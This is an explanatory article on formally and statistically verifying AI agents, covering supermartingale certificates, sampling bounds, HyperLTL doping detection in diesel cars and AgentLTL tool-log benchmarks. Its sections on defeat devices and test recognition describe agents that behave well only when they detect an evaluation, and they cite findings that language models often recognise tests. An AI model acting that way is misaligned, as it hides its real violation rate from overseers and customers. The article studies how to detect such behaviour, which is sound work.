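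The agent that replies with probability 0.001 has a simple certificate for the reply rule. Let A contain the states with an unanswered ticket and B the states without one, and let V be 1,000 in A and 0 in B. While a ticket is open, the expected next value is 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, so V falls by 1 in expectation. When no ticket is open, a new one can raise V by at most 1,000. The conditions hold, so the agent satisfies the reply rule with probability 1. The certificate also gives the mean wait, 1,000, which the verdict leaves out.

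Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. The 2024 paper reduces the search to solving inequalities, if the user fixes the general form of V and of the controller. In one example, a number x starts at 100, and each step multiplies it by a factor κ and adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The number has to settle between −1 and 1 without dropping below −1 first. The choices κ = 0.5 and V = x + 1 solve the problem, because V then falls by x/2 on average, which is at least 0.5 as long as x is 1 or more. The proof also needs an invariant, a set of states that the process never leaves, to rule out a drop below −1. The prototype handled continuous systems with piecewise affine equations (linear within each of several regions), which is still far from handling a trained policy network.

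A certificate that a property holds with probability 1 can't be given for an agent that has a small but acceptable risk of violating it. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first certificate showing that an ω-regular property holds with probability at least p. It has a safety part and a liveness part, much like Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. The safety part shows that the process stays inside a certain set of states with probability at least p. The liveness part shows that, with probability 1, the process either leaves that set or keeps making the required visits forever.

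Their running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number drawn evenly from the range −2 to 1, and the walk stops for good if it ever passes 100. The requirement is GF(x ≤ 0), that the walk be at or below zero infinitely often. It can't have probability 1, because an unlucky series of steps could carry the walk past 100. For the safety part, take V = x − 100, which is at most −97 at the start and reaches 0 at the edge of the danger zone. It falls by 0.5 per step on average, and its change at each step lies in a range of width 3. The theorem then bounds the probability of ever reaching the danger zone by

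exp(8 × (−97) × 0.5 / 3²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The liveness part can use V = x + 2 for positive x. This V also falls by 0.5 per step on average, so a walk that stays below 100 keeps returning to zero or below. Henzinger and colleagues tested their search program on similar random walks, again without a neural policy.

At this point, a failed search could mean either that the property was false or that it was true but no certificate of the required form existed. Abate and Ichtchenko partly resolve this ambiguity for processes with countably many states (states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). They prove that a certificate of their form exists whenever an ω-regular property holds with probability 1. If the property holds with a lower probability, there are certificates that come arbitrarily close to that probability.

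Their method reduces a property to questions about reaching regions from which the system may not return. In the casino, the coin is biased against any gambler in debt. The chance of ever becoming solvent again is below 1 by a fixed margin, so infinitely many recoveries have probability 0 and every gambler ends up in debt for good. This result is a theorem about which certificates exist, and someone still has to find them.

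Reinforcement learning may already produce suitable candidate certificates. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the value function, which gives the total reward that a policy can expect from each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Suppose the agent reaches its goal, stays there and receives a reward of 1 per step from then on. If the agent is deterministic and its environment predictable, the value n steps from the goal is γⁿ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 90.4 from ten steps away and 91.4 from nine. The highest possible value is 100, so the difference between 100 and the value falls as the agent approaches the goal. The paper proves that, with suitable rewards, this difference is a certificate for any ω-regular property that the policy satisfies with probability 1, provided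 that the policy also meets certain bounds on expected times or visits. The theorems cover continuous state spaces.

The experiments are much more modest, using a 20 × 20 maze with slippery floors, deterministic policies and exact value functions. For each of eight specifications, the researchers compared a policy that satisfies it with one that doesn't. The certificate conditions held for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. The researchers leave value functions approximated by neural networks to future work.

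That step could be difficult. In the example with γ = 0.99, a step towards the goal changes the value by 0.91 when the agent is ten steps away, but by only about 0.00004 when it is a thousand steps away. Approximation errors larger than that could easily break the certificate far from the goal. Researchers have trained neural networks to supply certificates for narrower requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. According to Abate and colleagues, no comparable data-driven method exists yet for ω-regular properties in general.

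### Temperature

Language models have a setting that changes the policy without changing a single weight. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and softmax turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. The temperature T divides the scores first:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token. Suppose the support agent chooses between *verify* and *refund* by writing one token, and *verify* scores 7 points higher. The table gives the chance of an unchecked refund, assuming every ticket produces the same scores and the draws are independent.

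| Temperature | Chance per ticket | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.03 | almost 1 |

A verdict at one temperature is weak evidence about another, so a developer who raises the temperature to make replies less repetitive has to repeat the check. At any temperature above 0, softmax gives every token a positive probability, at least before rounding. Many systems then discard the least likely tokens before drawing. This can remove a dangerous action, but only in states where its probability falls below the cut-off.

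Real actions usually take more than one token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of an action is the sum over all answers that the parser reads as that action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, and a model that reasons before acting writes far more than 20 tokens. These are too many terms to add up, so the developer can compute the exact values of π(a | s) that the induced chain requires only by restricting the model to a short list of answers. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate them by running the same prompt repeatedly.

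Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove these difficulties. By convention, the model then always writes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but a hosted model can still give different answers. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order when the number of requests changes, and the rounding errors described earlier can then change which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes. Every later token depends on the one that changed, so the rest of the answer may differ completely. Fixing the random seed, as Gross and colleagues did for their small language models, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't by itself fix the order of additions.

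The server's load may differ between noon and midnight, and it can affect many conversations at once, so it would be a mistake to model this variation as a fixed, independent probability at each step. A more cautious model includes both actions wherever two are nearly tied, and the checker reports the highest probability of a violation over all ways of choosing between them. Gross and Spieker use a model of this kind, in which several actions can be available in a state, as an intermediate step before they add the policy's probabilities.

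The worst-case analysis is pessimistic because, if *verify* and *refund* are nearly tied in even one reachable state, it assumes that the agent issues the refund every time it reaches that state. A developer with good evidence that the server reverses the order of two such actions at most once in a hundred times, whatever the load, could instead give the refund a probability between 0 and 0.01 and solve the resulting interval Markov decision process.

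## What do sampled runs show if the agent has adapted to the tests or can recognise them?

Even when a language model has too many possible answers to enumerate, or nobody can write down a model of its customers, the developer can run the agent many times and count violations. Statistical model checking uses that count to bound the probability of a violation. The bound assumes that nobody used the test runs to develop the agent and that the agent behaves the same way in those runs as it does in use, but both assumptions can fail for a learned agent.

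### From clean runs to a bound

The developer picks a formula with a fixed horizon and a deadline for any reply it requires, so that a monitor can determine whether each run violates it. The developer then draws n conversations at random from the kind the agent will handle in use, runs the agent on each with fresh random choices, and uses the monitor to count the violations.

Let p be the probability that a run violates the formula. If the runs are independent, all n are clean with probability

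(1 − p)ⁿ.

A larger p makes a clean result less likely. If the true rate were p₀ or more, the chance of n clean runs would be at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The developer therefore chooses n large enough that

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p₀),

and after n clean runs concludes with confidence 1 − δ that the violation rate is below p₀.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence |
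|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Ruling out a violation rate of p₀ or more at 95% confidence takes about 3 / p₀ runs without a violation. For p₀ = 5%, the exact number is 59. An agent with a violation rate of 5% or more would complete 59 runs without a violation at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the violation rate of an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being below 5%.

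The method also works when some runs fail, but the upper bound rises, from 5% to about 7.8% with one violation in 59 runs. To estimate the violation rate to within ε, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a larger error after n runs to 2·exp(−2nε²). Estimating the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence then requires 18,445 runs.

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the state space, and the agent may be stochastic. But the conclusion is weaker than a proof would give. A bound of 0.1% per conversation still allows an average of almost 1,000 unverified refunds in a million conversations.

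### When the agent has already seen the tests

A perfect score on the visible suites in SpecBench, which average 59 tests, does not establish that an agent's failure rate is below 5%, because the formula (1 − p)ⁿ applies to an agent that was fixed before anyone drew the tests. A lookup table that stores all 59 test tickets, like the earlier policy with its 200 stored messages, passes with probability 1 whatever its violation rate on other tickets.

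A policy can pass every test without having memorised any of them. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies, each with a violation rate of exactly 5%, whose errors are unrelated. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 tests by luck, and the chance that at least one of them passes is over 99%. If the developer ships a policy because it passed, its perfect score is a result of that selection, and its violation rate is still 5%.

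We can correct for selection if the number of candidates is known. With K possible policies, the chance that any policy with a violation rate of p₀ or more passes all n tests is at most K(1 − p₀)ⁿ, however the developer chooses among them. Setting this equal to δ gives

n ≥ log(K / δ) / −log(1 − p₀).

For 100 candidates, 149 clean tests are enough to rule out a rate of 5%, and for a million candidates, 328 are. But training a neural network amounts to choosing among all possible settings of its weights. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ settings, for which the formula gives about 430 million tests. Networks often generalise much better than this worst case suggests, but the training score doesn't prove that a given network has done so.

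The original bound applies in full to fresh runs. If the developer freezes the policy and only then draws 59 new conversations, the policy cannot depend on them, so 59 clean verdicts again rule out a violation rate of 5%. This holds regardless of how the policy was trained or how many candidates came before it.

Reusing the fresh set weakens the evidence it provides. If a developer reads the failed conversations, repairs the agent and runs the same 59 conversations again, they have become training data. Reuse does much less harm if the developer learns only that the set as a whole failed. Ten attempts then count as ten candidates, and 104 runs per attempt give the same guarantee as 59 runs for a single attempt, even if every attempt uses the same 104. Each further detail the developer learns about the failures weakens this argument.

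Fresh tests also have to be representative of real use to bound the failure rate there. SpecBench's hidden tests were not drawn at random from real use, so passing them does not give such a bound, however many the agent passes.

### Searching for violations

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the word "urgent" appears in one ticket in 10,000 and always makes the agent skip the identity check, the agent has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 fresh runs. The resulting 0.1% bound on the failure rate is correct, but the developer still doesn't know about a defect that any dishonest customer could exploit.

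For physical systems, a search can use robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a formula of signal temporal logic. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini et al., 2023) gives the standard definition.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two |
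| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G φ between times a and b | the smallest value of φ in that interval |
| F φ between times a and b | the largest value of φ in that interval |

In one example, a robot must stay at least a metre from an obstacle for 100 steps and come within 0.1 metres of its destination during the last ten. Suppose that in one run the robot passes the obstacle at 1.3 metres and gets within 0.04 metres of the destination. The margins are 0.3 and 0.06 metres, and the robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.06.

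A falsification tool tries to minimise the robustness. It picks starting conditions and disturbances, simulates a run, computes the robustness and adjusts the disturbances to push it below zero, which means the run violates the specification. Scher and colleagues name three widely used tools, S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI, which only need to run the system and observe its output.

The search can also go wrong in the robot example, because the margin for the destination can never exceed 0.1. A run that passes the obstacle at 1.3 metres and one that passes at 5 metres get the same score whenever both reach the destination, so the score does not show that the search is getting closer to a collision. Rescaling the margins can help. A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the disturbances raises the robustness although a very different disturbance would cause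 a violation. According to Scher and colleagues, techniques such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms reduce this problem but require more computation.

The refund rule offers no margin to minimise, because the agent either has or hasn't paid too early. In *Requirement-Based Testing*, Sankur, Jéron and colleagues (2026) use the requirement's automaton to measure progress towards such all-or-nothing goals. They treat testing as a game in which the tester chooses inputs and the program responds with outputs. They favour inputs that let the tester force the automaton into the target state, or reach it if the program happens to give a suitable output. If a violation requires ten particular inputs in a row, each chosen from four options, random testing finds the sequence about once in a million attempts. If the automaton registers each correct input, the tester can find them one at a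 time, in about 40 attempts on average. This guidance made their search faster in experiments on two distributed algorithms and a planning problem.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

A violation found by search is as conclusive as any other, provided that the simulated disturbance can really occur. A search that finds nothing proves very little, because there may be violations among the runs it didn't cover. Ten thousand clean runs drawn at random from normal use would bound the violation rate in normal use, but 10,000 clean runs from a falsification tool don't, because the tool selects runs for their difficulty.

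Sankur and colleagues call a test algorithm complete if it returns a run that reaches the target whenever one exists, and almost-surely complete if it does so with probability 1. If a complete algorithm stopped without finding such a run, that would prove the target is unreachable. Almost-sure completeness sets no time limit, so a tester who has found nothing after a week can't rule out a violation that would take much longer to find.

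### Sampling rare failures

Importance sampling finds failures efficiently, as a search does, and also estimates the failure rate. The tester draws situations w from a distribution Q in which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by P(w) / Q(w), where P is the distribution in real use. The estimated failure rate is the average of these weights over all runs, with clean runs counting as 0.

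For the agent that mishandles urgent tickets, the tester could make half of the test tickets urgent. An urgent ticket then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, about 500 tickets are urgent and all of those fail. The estimated failure rate is therefore 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Random sampling would have needed about 10,000 tickets to produce one failure.

A poor choice of Q can make the estimate worse than one from random sampling. In the same test, a calm ticket has a weight of almost 2, so one unexpected failure on such a ticket would add 0.002 to the estimate, twenty times the rate found above.

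Another technique, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure in stages. The tester sets a series of falling robustness thresholds and estimates how often runs that fall below one threshold go on to fall below the next. If one in ten do so at each of six stages, the failure rate is one in a million, and the tester may need only thousands of runs to estimate it.

Scher and colleagues propose a sampler that generates new failing runs and estimates their total probability, even for a system whose inner workings are hidden. The sampler requires a known probability distribution for the disturbances, and that distribution must not depend on the system's state. An engineer can often measure sensor noise well enough to provide one, but nobody has such a distribution for what customers write. A tester who doesn't suspect the word "urgent" also has no reason to make it more common in the tests.

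### Defeat devices

Every bound so far applies to the violation rate in the runs the tester observes. If the agent can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, fresh tests still give a valid bound on that rate, but the rate in deployment may be different.

Diesel cars are the best-documented case. From 2015 on, investigators found that millions of them contained defeat devices, software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust less at other times. In *Facets of Software Doping*, Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018) group such software with printers that reject compatible ink from other brands and phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark. They call software doped if its maker has hidden a function in it that serves someone else's interest at the expense of the user or society.

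This definition depends on intent, which is hard to establish. Barthe and colleagues describe an update that disabled iPhones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be a fault. They therefore look for a criterion based on behaviour alone. Such a criterion also suits learned agents, since training can produce a policy that acts differently in tests without anyone planning it.

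No LTL formula can express the requirement that an agent behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Suppose two support agents both follow the company's rules, but the first always asks for two identity documents and the second always asks for one. A third agent asks for two documents when a conversation shows signs of being a test, such as a test account number, and for one otherwise. Every run of the third agent is also a possible run of one of the first two. An LTL formula applies to each run separately, so if the first two agents satisfy it, the third does too. A property that accepts the first two agents but rejects the third must relate runs to one another, which makes it a hyperproperty.

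### Comparing two runs in HyperLTL

D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, use HyperLTL, which adds variables for runs to LTL. The quantifiers ∀π and ∃π mean "for every run π" and "for some run π", and *refund*_π means that a refund occurs in run π at the current step. Let i_π stand for everything the agent reads in run π except the marks of being a test, and o_π for everything it does. A deterministic agent ignores the marks if it satisfies

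∀π₁. ∀π₂. (o_π₁ = o_π₂) W (i_π₁ ≠ i_π₂).

The formula requires the agent's actions in any two runs to be the same until the inputs differ. The marks are not part of i, so one run may have them and the other may not. The table shows two runs that violate the formula.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in both runs | request for a refund | – | – | – |
| Actions with a test account | – | verify | refund | reply |
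| Actions with an ordinary account | – | refund | reply | – |

At position 1 the inputs have been identical so far, but the agent verifies the customer in one run and pays in the other.

An agent that satisfies the formula can't behave well only in tests. For every unmarked run, there is a marked run with the same inputs in which the agent acts identically. So if it keeps the refund rule in all marked runs, it also keeps it in all unmarked ones. This only works if the inputs include the full text of every message, since an agent may well treat two different requests differently.

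D'Argenio and colleagues also cover programs that can respond to the same input in different ways. In their terms, the mark is a parameter of the program, like the brand of a printer's cartridge, and the formula begins ∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₂′. For every run π₁ with a permitted parameter and a standard input, and every run π₂ with another permitted parameter, there must be a run π₂′ with the same parameter as π₂ and the same inputs and outputs as π₁.

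Such a formula is much harder to check. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that testing can neither confirm nor refute it in general. To refute it, the tester would have to show that the program can never produce a certain output, and the tester can't conclude that just because the output hasn't appeared so far.

### Tolerances for inputs and outputs

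A car in the laboratory never receives exactly the inputs it receives on the road, so a requirement about identical inputs doesn't constrain a defeat device. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore compare inputs that are merely close. They choose a set of standard inputs, *StdIn*, such as the official driving cycle, along with a distance between inputs, a distance between outputs and tolerances κ_i and κ_o. A deterministic program is robustly clean if

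∀π₁. ∀π₂. StdIn_π₁ → ( d(o_π₁, o_π₂) ≤ κ_o W d(i_π₁, i_π₂) > κ_i ).

As long as a run's inputs stay within κ_i of a standard run's inputs, its outputs must stay within κ_o of the standard outputs. Once the inputs differ by more than κ_i, the program may behave differently, for example to protect the engine.

Their toy engine shows how this catches a doped program. The throttle x ranges from 0 to 2, but the laboratory uses only values up to 1. Emissions are x³ / (2 × dose), where the dose is the amount of cleaning fluid injected. The honest program always injects x², so it emits x/2. The doped program does the same up to 1 but injects only x above that, so it emits x²/2 there. With κ_i = 2 and κ_o = 1, we can compare a throttle of 1 with a throttle of 2. The honest program's emissions rise from 0.5 to 1, which is within the tolerance κ_o, but the doped program's rise from 0.5 to 2, which exceeds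 it.

For a version with feedback and noise, D'Argenio and colleagues used the model checker MCHyper to prove that the honest program is robustly clean and the doped one isn't. MCHyper does not accept formulas that mix ∀ and ∃, so they first rewrote their formulas by hand. When they reduced the step between emission values from 0.05 to 0.00625, the doped model grew from 3,756 to 175,944 transitions, and each check of it went from under two seconds to over 90. They acknowledge that this severely limits the size of the systems they can check.

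### Tests on a real car

Manufacturers don't publish their engine software, so an outsider has to test the car itself. Biewer and colleagues put a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a Renault diesel engine on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. They measured nitrogen oxides on the official 1,180-second European cycle and on variants of it. The tolerances were 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for emissions.

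In November 2020, a larger group repeated the experiment with the same car model and more variants, and followed the official procedure more closely. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

| Driving cycle | Emissions (mg/km) | Excess over the official cycle | Beyond the tolerance of 180? |
|---|---|---|---|
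| 2019: official cycle | 180 | – | – |
| 2019: harder acceleration | 204 | 24 | no |
| 2019: speed varied by a 5 km/h wave | 584 | 404 | yes |
| 2020: official cycle, mean of two runs | 182 | – | – |
| 2020: parts of the city section reordered | 392 and 316 | 210 and 134 | yes and no |
| 2020: cycle driven twice, second half | 382 and 408 | 200 and 226 | yes and yes |
| 2020: speed varied by a 5 km/h wave | 483 and 632 | 301 and 450 | yes and yes |

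In three of the six runs on variants in 2020, the human driver strayed more than 15 km/h from the planned speed at some point, often by braking or accelerating slightly too late. Under the original definition, such a run passes automatically because its input is no longer close to the standard one. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues therefore also allow the inputs to be shifted in time. With a shift of two or three seconds, all six runs count, and five fail.

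The doubled cycle is the most persuasive test. Common cleaning systems work better, or at least no worse, in a hot engine, yet emissions nearly doubled after the first 1,180 seconds. The researchers see no physical explanation and note that a simple timer could produce this pattern. The wave is weaker evidence because frequent acceleration can also raise emissions in a car without cheating software, though the researchers consider the increase too large for that explanation. Driving a car known to be clean through the same cycles would have made the comparison more convincing.

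Even on the official cycle, the car emitted three times its certified value of 60.8 mg/km and more than twice the legal limit of 80 mg/km. Repeated runs of one variant differed by up to 149 mg/km, nearly as much as the tolerance. One reason may be that the cleaning system occasionally regenerates itself at times an outside observer can't predict.

A robustly clean car passes every such test. A failed test is therefore evidence of doping if the tester knows the full range of emissions the car can produce on the official cycle. Passing every test doesn't prove that the car is clean. Biewer and colleagues explain that part of the definition of robust cleanness requires a view of all the car's possible runs at once, whereas a tester sees one run at a time.

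### Stochastic agents

A stochastic agent violates the exact HyperLTL formula even if it isn't cheating, because two runs on the same message can differ by chance. An agent can satisfy the version with ∃ even if it behaves very differently in tests and in use. For example, suppose an agent gives every action a positive probability, but makes an unverified refund with probability 0.001 in tests and 0.9 in use. Every finite sequence of actions possible in one setting is also possible in the other, so the agent satisfies the formula over a fixed horizon.

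The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. A natural requirement is that, for the same inputs, the probability of any event changes by at most κ when the marks are removed. Then for every formula φ,

P(violation of φ in use) ≤ P(violation of φ in tests) + κ.

D'Argenio and colleagues leave open whether probabilities could be used in place of their distances. In practice, a tester can't check every possible event and has to choose a few that matter.

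For a single formula, if 368 runs with the marks and 368 without them show no violations, the zero-failure bound lets the tester conclude with 95% confidence that both violation rates are below 1%, and so differ by less than one percentage point. Each group needs 368 runs, rather than the 299 needed for one bound alone, because the two bounds share the permitted 5% chance of error. If some runs fail, the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, but needs about 88,000 runs in each group to estimate the difference to within one percentage point.

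### Can language models recognise a test?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

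A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation, and gives causal evidence that this awareness made covert rule-breaking less frequent. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and may well be better at telling tests from real use.

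A bound from sampled runs can be invalid even if the agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose an agent violates a rule in 5% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its violation rate in tests is then 1%, so it passes all 59 fresh runs with a probability of 55%, not the 5% that the bound assumes.

### When the tester doesn't know the cue

The formulas above require the tester to separate the inputs that could reveal a test from the rest. This is easy for a printer, where the suspicious parameter is obvious. It is harder for a car, whose software can read the outside temperature, the sideways acceleration, the time since the engine started and much else, any of which might reveal that the car is in a laboratory. Each variant in the emission tests checks a different guess about how the software recognises a test. Reordering the cycle could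 expose software that relies on a memorised speed profile, and driving it twice could expose software that relies on a timer or a check for a cold engine. But every drive took place on a dynamometer, so a car that recognised the rollers, for instance from the lack of sideways acceleration, would have kept its emissions low throughout and passed.

A language model has many more possible cues, including invented names, a suspiciously tidy database, a date that doesn't match the news, or a customer who never makes typing errors. Just 20 cues, each present or absent, give over a million combinations. Changing one cue at a time works if the agent needs to see all of them before it treats a conversation as a test, because removing any one changes its behaviour. But if any one cue is enough, the comparison shows no difference. For example, an agent that looks for either a test account or an invented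 name still recognises the test when the tester removes only one of them. A trained network may also rely on a blend of small statistical differences that nobody could list.

Developers can avoid guessing by starting tests from recorded real conversations. These contain no artificial cues at first, but once the agent does something the original agent didn't, someone has to invent the customer's next message.

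The remaining option is to sample from actual use. If a developer picks 2,995 real conversations at random after release, checks them with the monitor and finds no violations, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate in use is below 0.1%, even if the agent can tell tests from real use. This works only if the agent can't tell which conversations will be checked and the records are accurate. Like any monitoring after release, it also finds violations only after they have affected customers.

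## What has temporal checking found in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs such as a customer database or a payment service. Each call leaves an entry in a log, and a monitor can read that log as a run. Since 2025, several research groups have checked such logs against rules about order. Most of their results concern compliance, or how often agents follow the rules. An experiment tests for over-fitting only if it compares the agent's performance on tasks used to develop it with its performance on tasks not used in development. Among the studies described here, only a training experiment with a system called AgentLTL makes that comparison.

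### From a tool log to a run

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each call as

c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),

where n_i is the tool's name, a_i its arguments, r_i the result and i the position in the run. For the support agent, position 0 might hold a call to the identity-check tool for customer 17 with the result "confirmed", and position 1 a payment to customer 17. The labels come from these entries, and *verify* should be true only where the result is "confirmed".

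Rules about order suit these logs well. The entries are separate, ordered events, so a program can check them without interpreting any text, and the same rule applies to every conversation. Many failures also can't be detected from a single call. For example, a payment to customer 17 may be correct or a serious mistake depending on what came before it. A log of calls is much less useful for judging whether a reply was true or polite.

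The arguments also help with a weakness of the simple refund rule, which lets an agent verify one customer and then pay another. AgentLTL uses first-order formulas, which can refer to particular customers, files or numbers. The refund rule becomes

for every customer c: (¬refund(c)) W verify(c).

To check it, a program substitutes each customer named in the log for c and evaluates the resulting formulas. This always finishes because the log is finite.

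### Right answers in the wrong order

AgentLTL combines many constraints into one compliance score. If G_P is the set of constraints κ_i for a task, each with a weight w_i, and V is the subset that the run violates, the score is

C = 1 − (total weight of V) / (total weight of G_P).

The score gives a weight of 4 to the overall order of calls, 3 to the order of a particular pair and to the number of calls to a tool, 2 to choosing the right branch, 1.5 to the correctness of an argument stated in the prompt, and 1 to the exactness of any other argument. In one of the paper's tasks, the constraints have a total weight of 46.5, so a run that breaks the overall order and one pair constraint still scores 1 − 7/46.5 ≈ 0.85. If that pair were an identity check and a refund, the agent could have paid a stranger and still scored 0.85. The score is useful for comparing models, but each rule that matters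 still needs a separate verdict.

The benchmark has 12 templates, each a pattern of tool calls such as a loop, a branch or both. In the simplest, the model calls a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result to a total once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the first two results are 2 and 5, the total is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, so the model should stop. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as "tool_a". For each task, a program carries out the procedure, records the correct run and derives the constraints from it.

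The way the checker evaluates basic propositions limits what the benchmark shows about temporal logic. According to the paper's appendix, the checker evaluates a proposition such as "search was called" over the whole run, so it is true at every step if the call occurs anywhere. The formula G(search → F cite) should require a citation after every search, but under this rule it would also accept a run that cites first and searches afterwards. The benchmark avoids this problem by using ready-made predicates for order, and none of its six kinds of constraint uses G, F or U.

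Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each without any intervention.

| Model | Compliance | Correct answers | Overall-order checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 98.9% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 32.5% | 11% |
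| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% | 12% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always reached the right answer but seldom made its calls in the prescribed order. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure much better but got most answers wrong. Correct calls don't guarantee a correct answer because in the loop task, for instance, the model has to keep the running total itself.

An oracle that checks only answers would therefore miss most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's violations. It is less clear whether those violations matter. In one template, the model sends even numbers to one tool and odd numbers to another, then adds up the results. The order doesn't affect the sum, but the constraints come from a single correct run and require that run's order. Models also sometimes issue several calls at once when the procedure makes them one after another. That would be a serious failure if the calls were an identity check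 and a refund, but it may just be efficient if they were two independent sums.

These results don't show over-fitting, since nobody had tuned the models on these tasks. But they suggest how a developer could use temporal rules as regression tests, meaning tests rerun after every change to catch new faults. If a developer replaced Qwen3.5-397B with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correct answers on this benchmark would fall by less than five percentage points, which might look acceptable, but the pass rate for overall order would fall from 62% to 15%. As with any reused test set, passing is weaker evidence once the developer has adjusted prompts until the stored tasks pass.

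### Answers that cite nothing

AgentLTL can also check where an answer came from. Its grounding rule requires every file path, function name or other identifier in the final answer to appear in something the agent read during the run:

for every e in ent(a): e ∈ out(τ),

where ent(a) is the set of identifiers in the answer a, and out(τ) the set of those in the tool outputs of run τ. A violation suggests that the model answered from memory, which can go wrong without warning when the files have changed.

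Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories. The two larger models answered about half the questions correctly, but almost none of their correct answers satisfied the rule. This result may overstate how often the models relied on memory, because the implementation counts only files the agent opened, so an agent that found the right path in a directory listing would fail.

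A stricter prompt told the models to state only what they had read and otherwise to reply that they didn't know. With this prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B runs that satisfied the grounding rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its runs were both grounded and correct. Most of the improvement in the two larger models came from refusals, since "I don't know" satisfies the rule by containing no identifiers to check. The grounding rate alone therefore makes the prompt look much more effective than it was.

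A language model judged whether the runs supported the answers. It accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. An answer can evidently pass the rule without being well supported, though the language model can also make mistakes.

### Training on some patterns, testing on others

In the experiment most relevant to over-fitting, Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as part of the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 tasks built from 15 simplified templates. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from answering correctly and a quarter from staying close to the correct run. They then tested the model on tasks outside the training set.

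| Test tasks | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Trained patterns, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Two patterns kept out of training | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
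| The full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

After training, the model solved 15 more of the 39 tasks in each of two sets, one with different tool names and one with different patterns. A model that had only memorised sequences of tool names would have gained little on either set. Compliance on the unseen patterns rose by 17.5 percentage points. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9, as the model stopped cycling through tools without making progress.

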